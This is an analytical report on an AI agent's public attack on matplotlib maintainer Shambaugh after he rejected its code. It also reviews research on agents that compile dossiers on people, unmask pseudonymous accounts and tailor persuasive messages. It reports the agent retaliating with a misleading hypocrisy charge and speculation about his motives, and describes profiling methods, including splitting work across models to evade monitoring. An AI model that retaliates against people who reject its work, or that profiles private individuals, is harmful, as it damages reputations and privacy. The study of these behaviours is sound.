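Shambaugh rejected the code because of who was meant to do the task, not because it was too slow, so a better comparison would not have helped the agent much. To show hypocrisy, the agent needed evidence that he had broken that rule himself or applied it selectively.

Suppose Marta's market committee reserves two stalls for people who have never traded before. The baker, who already sells at three other markets, applies for one and Marta refuses. He then finds out that she has sold jam at seven markets and posts that she does what she forbids. Her jam sales don't break the rule, because it only keeps experienced traders out of the two reserved stalls. He would have a case if she had taken one of those stalls herself or given one to an experienced friend.

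Shambaugh's seven accepted changes, like Marta's seven markets, do not show hypocrisy. A double standard would have required him to take beginners' tasks himself or let another agent take one, and the log contains no record of either. He had left this task for a learner, which is evidence against the charge.

It is less certain how clearly matplotlib had written down the rule. In *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, written the day after the attack, Larson (2026) said that the maintainer had closed the request under the project's policy. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), which compares AI policies at six open-source organisations, goes further and refers to a "standing prohibition on autonomous-agent contributions".

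Dated copies of the policy make that description doubtful. The 2025 edition of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* advised people to be wary of posting chatbot output as comments and to make sure they understood any code an AI tool had helped with. By 21 November 2025, the maintainers had told contributors not to post such comments at all and had reserved the right to reject low-value AI-generated work. Neither version mentions agents. The earliest dated copy that explicitly bans them is from 23 February 2026, twelve days after the attack, when Golin (2026) pasted the policy into an email proposing that another open-source project, NuttX, adopt it. The maintainers therefore added the ban between November and February, possibly because of the attack.

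The guide's wording on beginners' tasks was also less strict than the maintainers' practice. Both 2025 versions describe good first issues as "particularly suited for new contributors", in a sentence that begins by welcoming any contribution. The agent had described this as its first contribution and planned to look for more such tasks, so on a literal reading it could claim to qualify. By June 2026 Matplotlib had brought the guide into line with that practice. It now bars agents from interacting with the project directly and warns that the maintainers will close AI-generated requests on good first issues.

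The agent could therefore have fairly complained that nothing in the guide kept agents away from beginners' tasks. The maintainers could have answered by pointing to the discussion under the issue or by rewriting the guide, as they later did. But the complaint would have shown only that the rule was vague, not that the maintainers were hypocritical.

Another point in the agent's favour is that it might have done better next time. Shambaugh argues that teaching is wasted on "ephemeral" agents, but OpenClaw agents save notes between sessions, and this one had published a list of lessons from its failed first attempt. But the maintainers wanted to bring people into a community and keep them there, and an agent that takes a beginner's task leaves one fewer for a person.

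The stated reason also explains the decision without assuming insecurity. Fuqua quotes Hoffmann, another matplotlib developer, as writing that agents "change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". A program can produce unlimited proposals, but a few volunteers still have to read them. Manita and Amari found that LLVM, a large compiler project, also bars AI contributions to good first issues. Since LLVM's rule has nothing to do with Shambaugh's self-esteem, his following the same rule is very weak evidence about his feelings.

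The agent also complained that Shambaugh had hidden other bots' comments on the issue. If he did, that was ordinary moderation, because the guide had told people since at least November not to post model output as comments.

### When an inconsistency is evidence

Philosophers call an argument that attacks a person instead of their position *ad hominem*, Latin for "to the person". In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton held that such arguments can be a reasonable way to question someone's credibility, although textbooks often treat them all as fallacies. In his view, they go wrong when the critic claims to have refuted the person's conclusion.

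In a circumstantial ad hominem, the critic points to a conflict between what people argue and what they do or who they are. *Tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", is the closely related reply that the accuser is guilty of the same thing. One of Walton's standard examples is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly ask whether the parent believes the advice, but the parent's habit doesn't make smoking any safer.

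Walton also discusses an old example in which a critic accuses a hunter of killing animals for amusement, and the hunter answers that the critic eats meat. The retort is flawed, though it sounds good, because eating meat and killing for amusement are different acts, and a person can object to one while doing the other. The agent's charge has the same flaw, because writing fast code and taking a beginner's task are different acts.

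A real inconsistency matters a lot when people have only the speaker's word to go on, but little when anyone can check the speaker's reason. If Marta swears that she never discusses applications in private, a message in which she does so is good evidence against her. But if she refuses the baker because his stall would block a fire exit, her own untidy shop is irrelevant, since anyone can measure the exit.

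A charge of hypocrisy is different when it is made against someone who enforces a rule, because the complaint may be about the enforcement itself. If a maintainer rejects strangers' code for a fault but accepts the same fault in friends' code, the inconsistency is the wrongdoing. The agent was making this kind of complaint, so it would be too quick to dismiss its post as a textbook fallacy. The agent sensibly looked for unequal treatment in past decisions, but its charge failed because it compared the wrong ones.

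The agent's claim about Shambaugh's motive is even weaker. Walton treats an allegation of bias as a separate type of ad hominem, in which the critic argues that a person has something to gain and so may not be weighing the evidence fairly. A financial interest can be documented, but the agent's only evidence that Shambaugh was insecure was the rejection that the insecurity was supposed to explain. Even if Shambaugh had felt threatened, the task would still have been reserved for learners.

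### How people respond to such charges

People seem to find "you too" arguments, which accuse an opponent of inconsistency, more reasonable than most textbook writers do. In *The (Un)Reasonableness of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (2000), van Eemeren, Meuffels and Verburg had Dutch participants rate the reasonableness of discussion snippets on a seven-point scale. Direct insults averaged about 2.9, allegations of a hidden interest about 3.9, "you too" replies about 4.5, and sound arguments about 5.3. The gap between insults and "you too" replies may help explain why the hypocrisy framing was more effective than calling Shambaugh insecure would have been by itself.

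Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, tested an explanation for why people react so strongly to hypocrisy. They proposed that condemning a misdeed signals that you don't commit it yourself, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation by deception. In five studies, participants judged people described in short stories.

The first two studies found that condemning bad behaviour made a person seem more moral, and did so more convincingly than a direct statement such as "I don't do that". In the third, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had lied about their own conduct. The fourth study is the most informative because it separates inconsistency from deception. Participants did not think badly of people who condemned something while admitting that they did it too, even though these people's actions contradicted their values just as much. The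 fifth study found that admitting to an unrelated fault did not have this effect.

On this theory, Shambaugh had done nothing to earn the dislike. Closing the request did not imply that he never writes performance improvements, and all those he has written are public under his name. His record would contradict the rejection only if the rejection were a moral stand against such work, so the agent had to present it as one. The theory also suggests that he could answer the charge well by saying openly that he does write such code and that he left this piece for a beginner.

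The stories in these studies told participants plainly what the hypocrite had done, whereas readers of the matplotlib attack had only the accuser's word that there was any contradiction. In three experiments, Effron, Markus and colleagues (2018, *Hypocrisy and Culture*) found that people condemned a misdeed more when it contradicted values the wrongdoer had preached, but that this difference was smaller among participants from Indonesia, India and Japan than among Americans. Matplotlib has users all over the world, so the same accusation may do more damage with some of them than with others.

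In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured how much attacks on a person reduce belief in that person's claims. They presented a series of scientific claims to 439 college students and, in a second experiment, to 199 adults. Each claim came with criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Participants then rated their attitude to the claim. Attacks on the scientist could lower support as much as criticism of the evidence did, and alleging a conflict of interest could lower it as much as alleging fraud.

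The second result is directly relevant to claims about motive. An accuser should be able to document fraud, because it is a specific act, but can allege a conflict of interest against almost anyone. The agent's claim that Shambaugh was protecting his status is this easier kind of allegation. But the participants were rating unfamiliar claims with little other information, and the experiments did not measure how long the damage lasted or whether a reply would have repaired it. Shambaugh's readers could look up the dispute, though most probably did not.

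Hostility can also count against the attacker. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, showed participants an online scientific debate in which one speaker used either neutral or aggressive language. Those who saw the aggressive version trusted the speaker less and found his information less credible. The attack on Shambaugh was aggressive throughout, so its tone may have put off some readers whom a calmer version would have convinced.

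### The quarter of comments

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, and he concluded from this that the attack had been effective and had persuaded "large swaths" of commenters.

The figure is Shambaugh's impression, and he does not say how many comments it covers, which sites they came from or how he decided which side a comment was on. People who comment differ from the much larger number who only read, and one person can comment many times. Shambaugh was also the target, so hostile comments may have stood out to him.

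Siding with the agent can also mean several things. The reader of Shambaugh's blog who would have preferred a technical rejection called the agent a victim, but did not accuse Shambaugh of insecurity. Another told him that people who fail to embrace AI will be left behind, but may well have thought so before the attack. Nobody measured how many people would have sided with the agent after reading a neutral report, so we don't know how many the post persuaded.

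Shambaugh says that people generally sided with the agent when someone had linked them directly to its blog, but not when they had read his account or the full GitHub discussion. This would make sense if the page people read first shaped their opinion. The blog presents his contribution history as evidence and leaves out the purpose of the task, so someone who reads only the blog has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

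Another possible explanation is that people who share a link to the agent's blog already sympathise with the agent, as do the people who follow them. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning readers to the attack, Shambaugh's account or the GitHub discussion, then asking what they thought of the decision and of him. If the groups' answers differed, the page they read would be the cause. Showing everyone the other pages and asking again would show how much of the first impression remained.

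Another OpenClaw agent soon made Shambaugh's estimate sound more solid than it was. In a comment its operator left under his post, the agent sympathised with him and called his figure "the 25% persuasion rate".

### Why a reply costs more

Shambaugh attributes the attack's success partly to the "bullshit asymmetry principle", which the programmer Alberto Brandolini popularised in 2013. The principle is that refuting a false or misleading claim takes far more effort than making one. The agent compared 25% with 36% in one line. To answer it, someone has to find the original benchmarks, establish what the rule was in February 2026, and explain what a percentage of running time means and why the project sets tasks aside for beginners, and many readers have left by the time the answer is complete.

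Shambaugh needed hours to draft his reply even though he already knew the project, the policy and the code. Someone new to the dispute would need longer. No one can refute the charge of insecurity, because it is a claim about his mind.

Replying also draws attention to the accusation. One commenter told Shambaugh that he had caused a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes it better known. But he was not trying to suppress the post, and silence would have left it as the only detailed account of the affair linked to his name.

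Research on corrections suggests that a reply should offer another explanation as well as a denial. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the flammable materials to explain the fire. They relied on that explanation much less when the correction also gave another cause, such as arson. A denial alone leaves the event unexplained, so people tend to fall back on the explanation they already have.

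In his reply on the closed request, Shambaugh explained that he had turned down the faster code because of the purpose of the task. If he had only denied being insecure, readers would still have wondered why he rejected it. He also pointed to the project's public guidelines and told the agent that the right response to a decision it disliked was to ask for an explanation. He did not guess at the operator's motives. He posted the reply in the same discussion as the link to the attack, so readers who traced the dispute to its source would find both.

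His later blog post was less effective on one point. After explaining the beginners' task, he added that the maintainers' later technical verdict made the question moot. This gave critics a second reason to dispute, and the reader who had called the agent a victim complained that the two reasons contradicted each other. A reply is easier to defend when it gives only the reason that applied at the time.

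Even a good reply has to reach the people, and now the programs, that read the accusation. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI agents from copying its pages, and when he tried to turn the block off after the attack, he could not work out how. The agent's post was on an ordinary public page, so a chatbot looking him up for an employer might have been able to open the accusation but not his reply.

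## Experiments in compiling dossiers from public sources

The agent that attacked Shambaugh did fairly shallow research, taking most of its material from his GitHub history and website. Paleka and colleagues built an agent that investigates people far more thoroughly, and in December 2026 they published what it found about volunteers.

### How the study worked

The agent compiled dossiers on about 140 people. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the project went through an ethics review and the volunteers gave informed consent.

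The volunteers could consent only for themselves, but describing a person's family and relationships means describing other people too. One dossier mentioned that a volunteer's relative, who presumably was never asked for consent, had been in a psychiatric institution.

*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives more detail on the procedure. The agent started with a name and enough other information to distinguish the person from others with the same name. It then searched, compared what it found, tested its guesses and wrote up the results, almost without supervision. It drew on social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. The researchers gave it no access to closed government or company systems.

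Paleka and colleagues describe these as sources that anyone can query online. The sources include leaked data as well as information that people chose to publish.

An average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. The paper's abstract confirms the main results, and the two news reports match on nearly all the finer figures.

### What the agent found

Of the 140 or so volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and answered questions about it. They rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average and found a median of 11 items surprising. The other fifty or so might have answered differently, for example if they stopped reading because the dossier upset or bored them.

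The agent uncovered an affair that one volunteer thought they had hidden well. It also worked out the home address of another volunteer, who was sure the address appeared nowhere online. In other cases it found a pseudonymous social media account, a family tie to a senior military officer, and the disappearance of a volunteer's father years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about.

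According to 爱范儿's news report, about 80% of the raters were shocked by at least one item in their dossier. Antipov, also in a news report, writes that about 80% thought at least one item was extremely hard to find. These are different results, because someone can be shocked to see their old address and still know that it is easy to look up. Twenty-seven percent of the raters thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

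Raters guessed that a dossier represented 30 hours of human work, but most of them had probably never investigated anyone. 爱范儿 multiplies their estimate by a professional's hourly rate to get about $2,200, compared with $100 for the agent, so the comparison is only as reliable as their guess. Twelve percent of the raters doubted that a specialist could have compiled such a detailed report at all.

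### Why combined facts reveal more

The agent reconstructed the dates of the volunteer's relationships with a former partner and the current one. Each set of dates was harmless on its own, but the two periods overlapped, which was enough to reveal an affair without any page mentioning it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, sort what software can learn about a person into three tiers. The first consists of facts that a page states outright, such as an email address. The second consists of facts that a reader can infer from a single source. In one of their examples, a blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn, a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can estimate the blogger's city and age from these details, though the blogger states neither. The third tier consists of facts that emerge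 only when someone combines several sources. Chen and colleagues link this to the "mosaic effect", in which pieces of information that are harmless separately become revealing together.

Combining a few facts can identify someone because each fact rules out many of the remaining candidates. Lermen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. People under 80 have about 29,200 possible birth dates, which gives about 58,400 combinations of birth date and gender. In a zip code with 8,000 residents, that is more than seven combinations per resident, so most residents have a combination that no one else there shares.

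The people who publish these facts usually have good reasons. In the case of Marta the pharmacist, a running club lists her age group beside her race time, the school thanks her for organising the fair, and a cousin posts photographs of a birthday party. None of them is exposing her or knows what the others have posted. Chen and colleagues explain the harm with the theory of contextual integrity, under which information carries expectations from the setting where people shared it. Marta's running club can publish her age group without wronging her, but a stranger who uses it to work out her date of birth breaks those expectations.

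Chen and colleagues also analysed 2,159 comments on a social media case in which AI search tools had assembled information about students. Many commenters felt violated and helpless, although much of the information, such as names and schools, was already public.

Their own profiling agent needs only a name and an affiliation to start. They report that its profiles were over 90% accurate, and that each took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3. This does not make it better value than the $100 dossiers, because a short career profile is much easier to get right than a long account of someone's private life.

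### The comparison with professional investigators

Paleka and colleagues hired three professional private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, because volunteers' ratings cannot show whether a human would have done better than the agent. The investigators and the agent tried to answer the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators spent about four hours on each investigation and could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

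The last column of the table divides the cost by the number of correct answers, given an average of 12.6 questions per person.

| Who investigated | Correct answers | Cost per person | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators | 55% | $284 | about $41 |
| Agent with a small budget | 55% | $16 | about $2.30 |
| Agent with a larger budget | 78% | $70 | about $7 |

The agent's first correct answers cost less than its later ones. Raising its score from 55% to 78% cost another $54 per person, or about $19 for each extra correct answer. This was still less than half of what the investigators' work cost per answer.

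The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could, so it did more than match their work at lower cost. The investigators might have found some of those answers with more time, though. The agent reached 78% with more than four times its original budget, so a fair comparison would give the investigators longer too.

The investigators were also at a disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses, visit places or consult some offline sources, all of which are a large part of their job. The result therefore applies only to online research. An investigator who can question neighbours or watch a house may still be better at finding out things that no website records, such as whether someone is usually at home on Thursdays.

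The sample is also effectively closer to seven cases than to 88, because the answers to a dozen questions about one person tend to be right or wrong together. Someone who has left few traces online is hard to investigate on almost every point. A few more volunteers would be unlikely to erase an eighteenfold difference in cost, but they could easily change the precise figure.

It is hard to say whether volunteers are easier or harder to investigate than other people. People who sign up for an AI study may spend more time online than most, which would make the agent seem more capable than it is. But people with a serious secret have good reason not to volunteer, so the study may understate how often a dossier would contain something damaging.

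### Errors in the dossiers

Nearly 97% of the raters found at least one error in their dossier. The dossiers were so long that they could be highly accurate and still contain an error. A detailed check of 20 of them found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. If every claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, a dossier with about 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a 12,800-word dossier can contain many more claims than that.

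One of the agent's mistakes was to take a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. The same kind of mistake can do damage when the wrong profile belongs to a person. If an agent confuses Marta with a namesake who has been to prison, everything it then finds about the namesake also goes into Marta's dossier.

In a more serious case, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. The volunteer said such an accusation could destroy someone's career. An agent could make this kind of mistake by treating a missing record as evidence. For example, Marta might list a prize from a pharmacists' association that never put its winners online, and an agent that finds no trace of it might conclude that she made it up.

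爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed in the study counted as potentially very harmful. At a rate of 3%, a hypothetical dossier of 400 claims, or one for every 32 words, would contain 12 false ones. One or two of those could seriously harm its subject, even though 97% of the claims were true.

### Why readers believe the false claims

A false claim is more believable when true ones surround it. Suppose Marta's employer receives a dossier that correctly describes her work on the market committee, her role in the school fair and her old drink-driving conviction, then falsely states that she invented one of her qualifications. The employer checks the first three claims, finds them true and believes the fourth.

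Checking a sample of claims rarely exposes a dossier like this. If 3% of the claims are false, someone who checks five at random has an 86% chance of finding nothing wrong. In practice, people check what is easy to look up, such as a job or an address, rather than a random sample. The agent probably gets those details right more often than it does a judgment about someone's honesty, because it can copy a job from a staff page but has to infer that somebody lied.

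Antipov warns that errors become especially dangerous when readers mistake a detailed, convincingly written dossier for a verified document.

The true claims also make it harder for Marta to reply. If she disputes only the qualification, she implicitly confirms the conviction. If she calls the whole dossier a smear, anyone who looks up the conviction will probably conclude that she is lying about the rest.

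The volunteers could spot the errors because they were reading about their own lives. Someone who orders a dossier on a stranger can't check it this way, and may not care about errors if they only want to hurt the stranger.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

When the agent found a volunteer's pseudonymous account, the volunteer could confirm that it was theirs. Lermen and colleagues, a team that includes three of the four people behind the dossier study, had already measured how often software gets such matches right.

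The system works in three stages. First, a language model reads everything an anonymous account has posted and extracts details that might help identify the writer, such as occupation, interests and passing remarks about their life. The system then converts these details into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and uses it to find the most similar profiles among thousands of candidates. Finally, a model reasons about a shortlist, picks the most likely match and checks it, or reports no match. The system also gives each match a confidence score, so the person running it can set the score required before it names anyone.

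The last stage can use details that a simpler comparison would miss. In an invented example from the paper, two accounts have reviewed the same film, and both mention the same actor, a rooftop fight and the neon lighting. Few of the many people who liked the film would pick out all three details.

Lermen and colleagues report recall and precision. Suppose that 100 members of a gardening forum write under pseudonyms, and that each also has a profile on a professional networking site. If the software names 60 of them and 54 of those names are right, its recall is 54% (54 of the 100 people it could have found) and its precision is 90% (54 of the 60 names it gave). An attacker who requires more confidence before naming anyone gets higher precision but lower recall.

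The system achieved up to 68% recall at 90% precision. At those rates, it would identify 68 people on the gardening forum correctly and seven or eight wrongly. The best method without a language model had close to zero recall at the same precision.

The share of people identified depends on the number of candidates and how much people write. In a test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. In a test on film discussions, the system identified 3% of people whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

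Lermen and colleagues gave descriptions of 338 Hacker News users to an agent with web access and asked it to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

The users in this experiment were probably easier to identify than most pseudonymous writers. To check whether a match was right, Lermen and colleagues needed users who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. They removed the names and links before the test, but users who had never tried to hide their identities had no reason to be careful in their posts. The researchers accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that precision should be less affected, because a well-calibrated system will return no match for a careful writer instead of a guess.

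A harder problem is that some writers have no matching profile at all. In most of the tests, every account had a match somewhere among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens otherwise:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. T is the share of those accounts that the software identifies correctly, and M is the share that it assigns to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match that the software assigns to someone anyway.

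Suppose that the software names the right person for 50% of accounts that have a match (T), names the wrong person for 2% of them (M), and names somebody for 2% of accounts that have no match (F). If every account has a match, precision is 96%. Now suppose that an attacker searches 10,000 accounts and only 100 have a match. The software names the right person for 50 of those 100 and the wrong person for two. It also names somebody for 198 of the other 9,900. Only 50 of its 250 names are right, so precision falls to 20% even though T, M and F are unchanged, and anyone who used the results to harass people would mostly target the wrong ones.

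An attacker can compensate by setting a higher confidence threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their system would still identify about 9% of the accounts that had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had one. This figure is shaky because, with matches that rare, 90% precision would require the system to name the wrong person for no more than about one unmatched account in a million. The test included only 5,000 unmatched accounts, too few to establish an error rate that low even if the system made no mistakes on them.

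### When an investigation is legitimate

Paleka and colleagues asked the volunteers what AI assistants should do when someone requests a profile of a person. Of the volunteers, 42% said that assistants should usually refuse, 14% said that they should usually help, and the remaining 44% took neither position. All the volunteers had agreed to be profiled, and most had just had an unpleasant surprise, so they may favour refusal more or less than the public does.

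There are good reasons not to refuse every such request. Reporters investigate people who don't want to be investigated, and an agent can help them work through large amounts of material. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that The New York Times built after the US Department of Justice released roughly three million pages of documents about the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The agent turned reporters' questions into database searches and returned answers with citations they could verify. More than 100 journalists used it, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories.

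Businesses also carry out due diligence, which means checking a person or company before making a deal. An investor may fairly want to know whether a founder has concealed a bankruptcy, and a charity whether its new treasurer has a fraud conviction. People may also want to investigate themselves, and Chen and colleagues designed their agent partly for this purpose. Shambaugh had removed his details from data brokers before the attack on him, and a dossier on himself would have shown him what he had missed.

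An assistant usually cannot verify who is asking or why, but it can judge what information a stated purpose requires. An investor researching a founder needs the founder's business record but not the medical history of the founder's sister. An assistant could therefore help with the first and decline the second without knowing whether the user is really an investor.

The newspaper's agent had other limits that would be useful elsewhere. It searched a fixed set of documents and news coverage, and it left the writing to reporters who could check its citations. Nguyen and colleagues argue that agents are most useful to newsrooms for exploring source material, not for writing autonomously.

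### Defences against profiling

One volunteer in the dossier study tried to mislead the agent by planting harmless, reversible falsehoods about themselves online. They thanked an invented girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, changed their birth year and home town on social media, and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent noticed that these details contradicted other sources and reported in the dossier that the volunteer was deliberately engaging in mild obfuscation. The invented girlfriend was the only falsehood that had any effect, making the agent use 5% more of its budget on checking.

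This test involved only one person, and the true details were already available elsewhere for comparison. Someone who had given a false birth year from the start might have had more success. But decoys can also harm the person who plants them. An employer who notices the wrong internship dates may think the applicant is dishonest, and a dossier that mentions deliberate obfuscation makes its subject seem to have something to hide.

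Chen and colleagues also examine whether people could use prompt injection in self-defence, by placing text on their own pages to confuse a profiling agent. This can protect only pages a person controls, and Marta does not control the running club's results or her cousin's photographs. AI companies are also trying to make their models ignore planted instructions, and each success would weaken this defence.

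Deleting old posts gives only partial protection. Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI services still showed details from deleted posts, including phone numbers. They reported such problems to the platforms concerned, but some never replied and only one indicated that it intended to act.

Organisations that publish information can do more to prevent this kind of profiling than the people it describes. Chen and colleagues suggest that these organisations remove metadata, the hidden information in a file about when and how it was made, and make it harder to link records about the same person. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. Such limits would hinder someone searching 89,000 accounts at once, but would hardly affect an agent that opens a few dozen pages about one person.

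An AI company might catch that agent by monitoring how people use its models. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because their system divides the work into summarising, searching and ranking, which all look ordinary. A long investigation of one private individual should be easier to recognise, since the target's name and the intrusive questions recur. But an operator can divide the work among several companies' models, as the matplotlib agent's operator did, or use an open model that no company monitors.

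Both teams withheld their software to avoid handing it to attackers. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to prioritise preventing the misuse of models for intrusive investigations of ordinary people, and to test for this ability before releasing a model, as they already do for cyberattacks. Their study offers a way to test for it using consenting volunteers, who can say what the model got right. Such a test would also need to count false accusations, because a model that finds fewer secrets but invents more could be just as dangerous to the people it investigates. The researchers also call for legal limits, because they expect that AI will otherwise give governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

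## Experiments in tailoring messages to the reader

Someone with a dossier on Marta the pharmacist could use it to attack her in public or to write messages meant to persuade her. Her age, politics, job and worries might suggest which arguments would move her. Experiments so far suggest that such details add little to the persuasiveness of a model's arguments about political issues, and that filling the arguments with facts helps more.

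To measure the effect of tailoring, researchers have to compare a model that has information about the reader with the same model without it. Comparing a model's tailored message with a person's message also measures how well the model argues in general. The most striking figure in this field comes from comparing a model with people.

Early studies disagreed about how much tailoring helps. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to a reader's personality, political ideology or moral values were more influential than its untailored ones, both for consumer products and for appeals about the climate. The University of Oxford (2024) announced a study of political messages in which GPT's best untargeted message was persuasive and targeting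 added little. The announcement suggests this may be because even leading models could not always reproduce how opinions vary among narrow demographic groups. A model that misjudges a group's opinions will tailor its messages to views that many of its readers don't hold.

### GPT-4 in a ten-minute debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested persuasion in live debates instead of single messages. They recruited 900 people in the United States, who first filled in a survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The software paired each person with either GPT-4 or another participant, gave the pair a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and assigned the sides at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the person's survey answers. Each ten-minute debate had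 an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. They compared three kinds of opponent with a human who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
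|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Only the first row's interval excludes zero, so only GPT-4 with personal data clearly did better than an ordinary human opponent.

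In every condition except the one with tailored GPT-4, people tended to move towards the side they had been assigned to argue. Some of tailored GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from avoiding this shift rather than from persuading people.

### What an 81% increase in the odds means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people agree with their opponent after debating a human. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 people out of 100, an increase of 15 people, or 37%.

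Someone who mistook the figure for an increase in probability would expect 72 people to agree instead of 55. The mistake gives an impossible result when the starting point is higher. If 60 of 100 people agreed after debating a human, an 81.2% increase in probability would give 109 out of 100, while the same increase in the odds would give 73.

The rise in probability also depends on how many people would have agreed anyway. If only 10 out of 100 would have, the increase in the odds brings the number to 17.

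Salvi and colleagues also report the same result as a percentage: tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812). This figure excludes ties and is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed. For example, suppose there were 100 pairs of similar people, with one person in each pair debating tailored GPT-4 and the other debating a human. If 50 pairs ended with equal scores, GPT-4's opponent would show more agreement in about 32 of the remaining pairs and the human's opponent in about 18.

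### The correction

The 81.2% figure compares a model that had personal data with humans who did not, so it cannot show that the data helped. The original article also compared GPT-4 with and without the data, and reported a statistically significant advantage for the version that had it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in September because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026).

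The corrected figure is a 48.7% increase in the odds, and the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.07. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if personal data made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The evidence is therefore only a little weaker than the original article claimed. But with 150 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a 2.9% decrease in the odds to a 127.6% increase (the confidence interval). Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation.

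The corrected article still states that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This claim is hard to support because neither GPT-4 nor the humans did reliably better with the information than without it. The human debaters also had no extra time to read and use the profile.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. The researchers found no meaningful difference in style between its tailored and untailored arguments. They suspect that the tailored ones raised different points, but they did not test this.

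### A larger test in Britain

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation.

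Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring messages. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's opinion and written reasons for holding it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations together with each participant's opinion, reasons and nine demographic or political details. In the third, a separate model used the same information to predict which of several draft replies would persuade the participant most, and the software sent that reply.

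Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points across all three methods, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so tailoring probably helped, but other changes helped much more. Untailored conversations already moved people by 8.5 points, so personal information made the models about 5% more persuasive. No single method added more than one point.

| Change | Average gain in points |
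|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the reader | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The last two rows show the effect of post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The two versions of GPT-4o were similar in size, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to post-training. The technique that added 2.32 points to open models added only 0.63 points to commercial models, perhaps because the commercial models' draft replies were more alike, which left less to choose from.

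It also raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to about nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive model therefore doesn't need the largest one, or one whose developer monitors its use.

Conversation also made the models more persuasive. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them a further 3.6 points. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

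### Facts, persuasion and accuracy

The researchers told the models to use various persuasive techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best. Models told to appeal to moral values, which is a form of tailoring, were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

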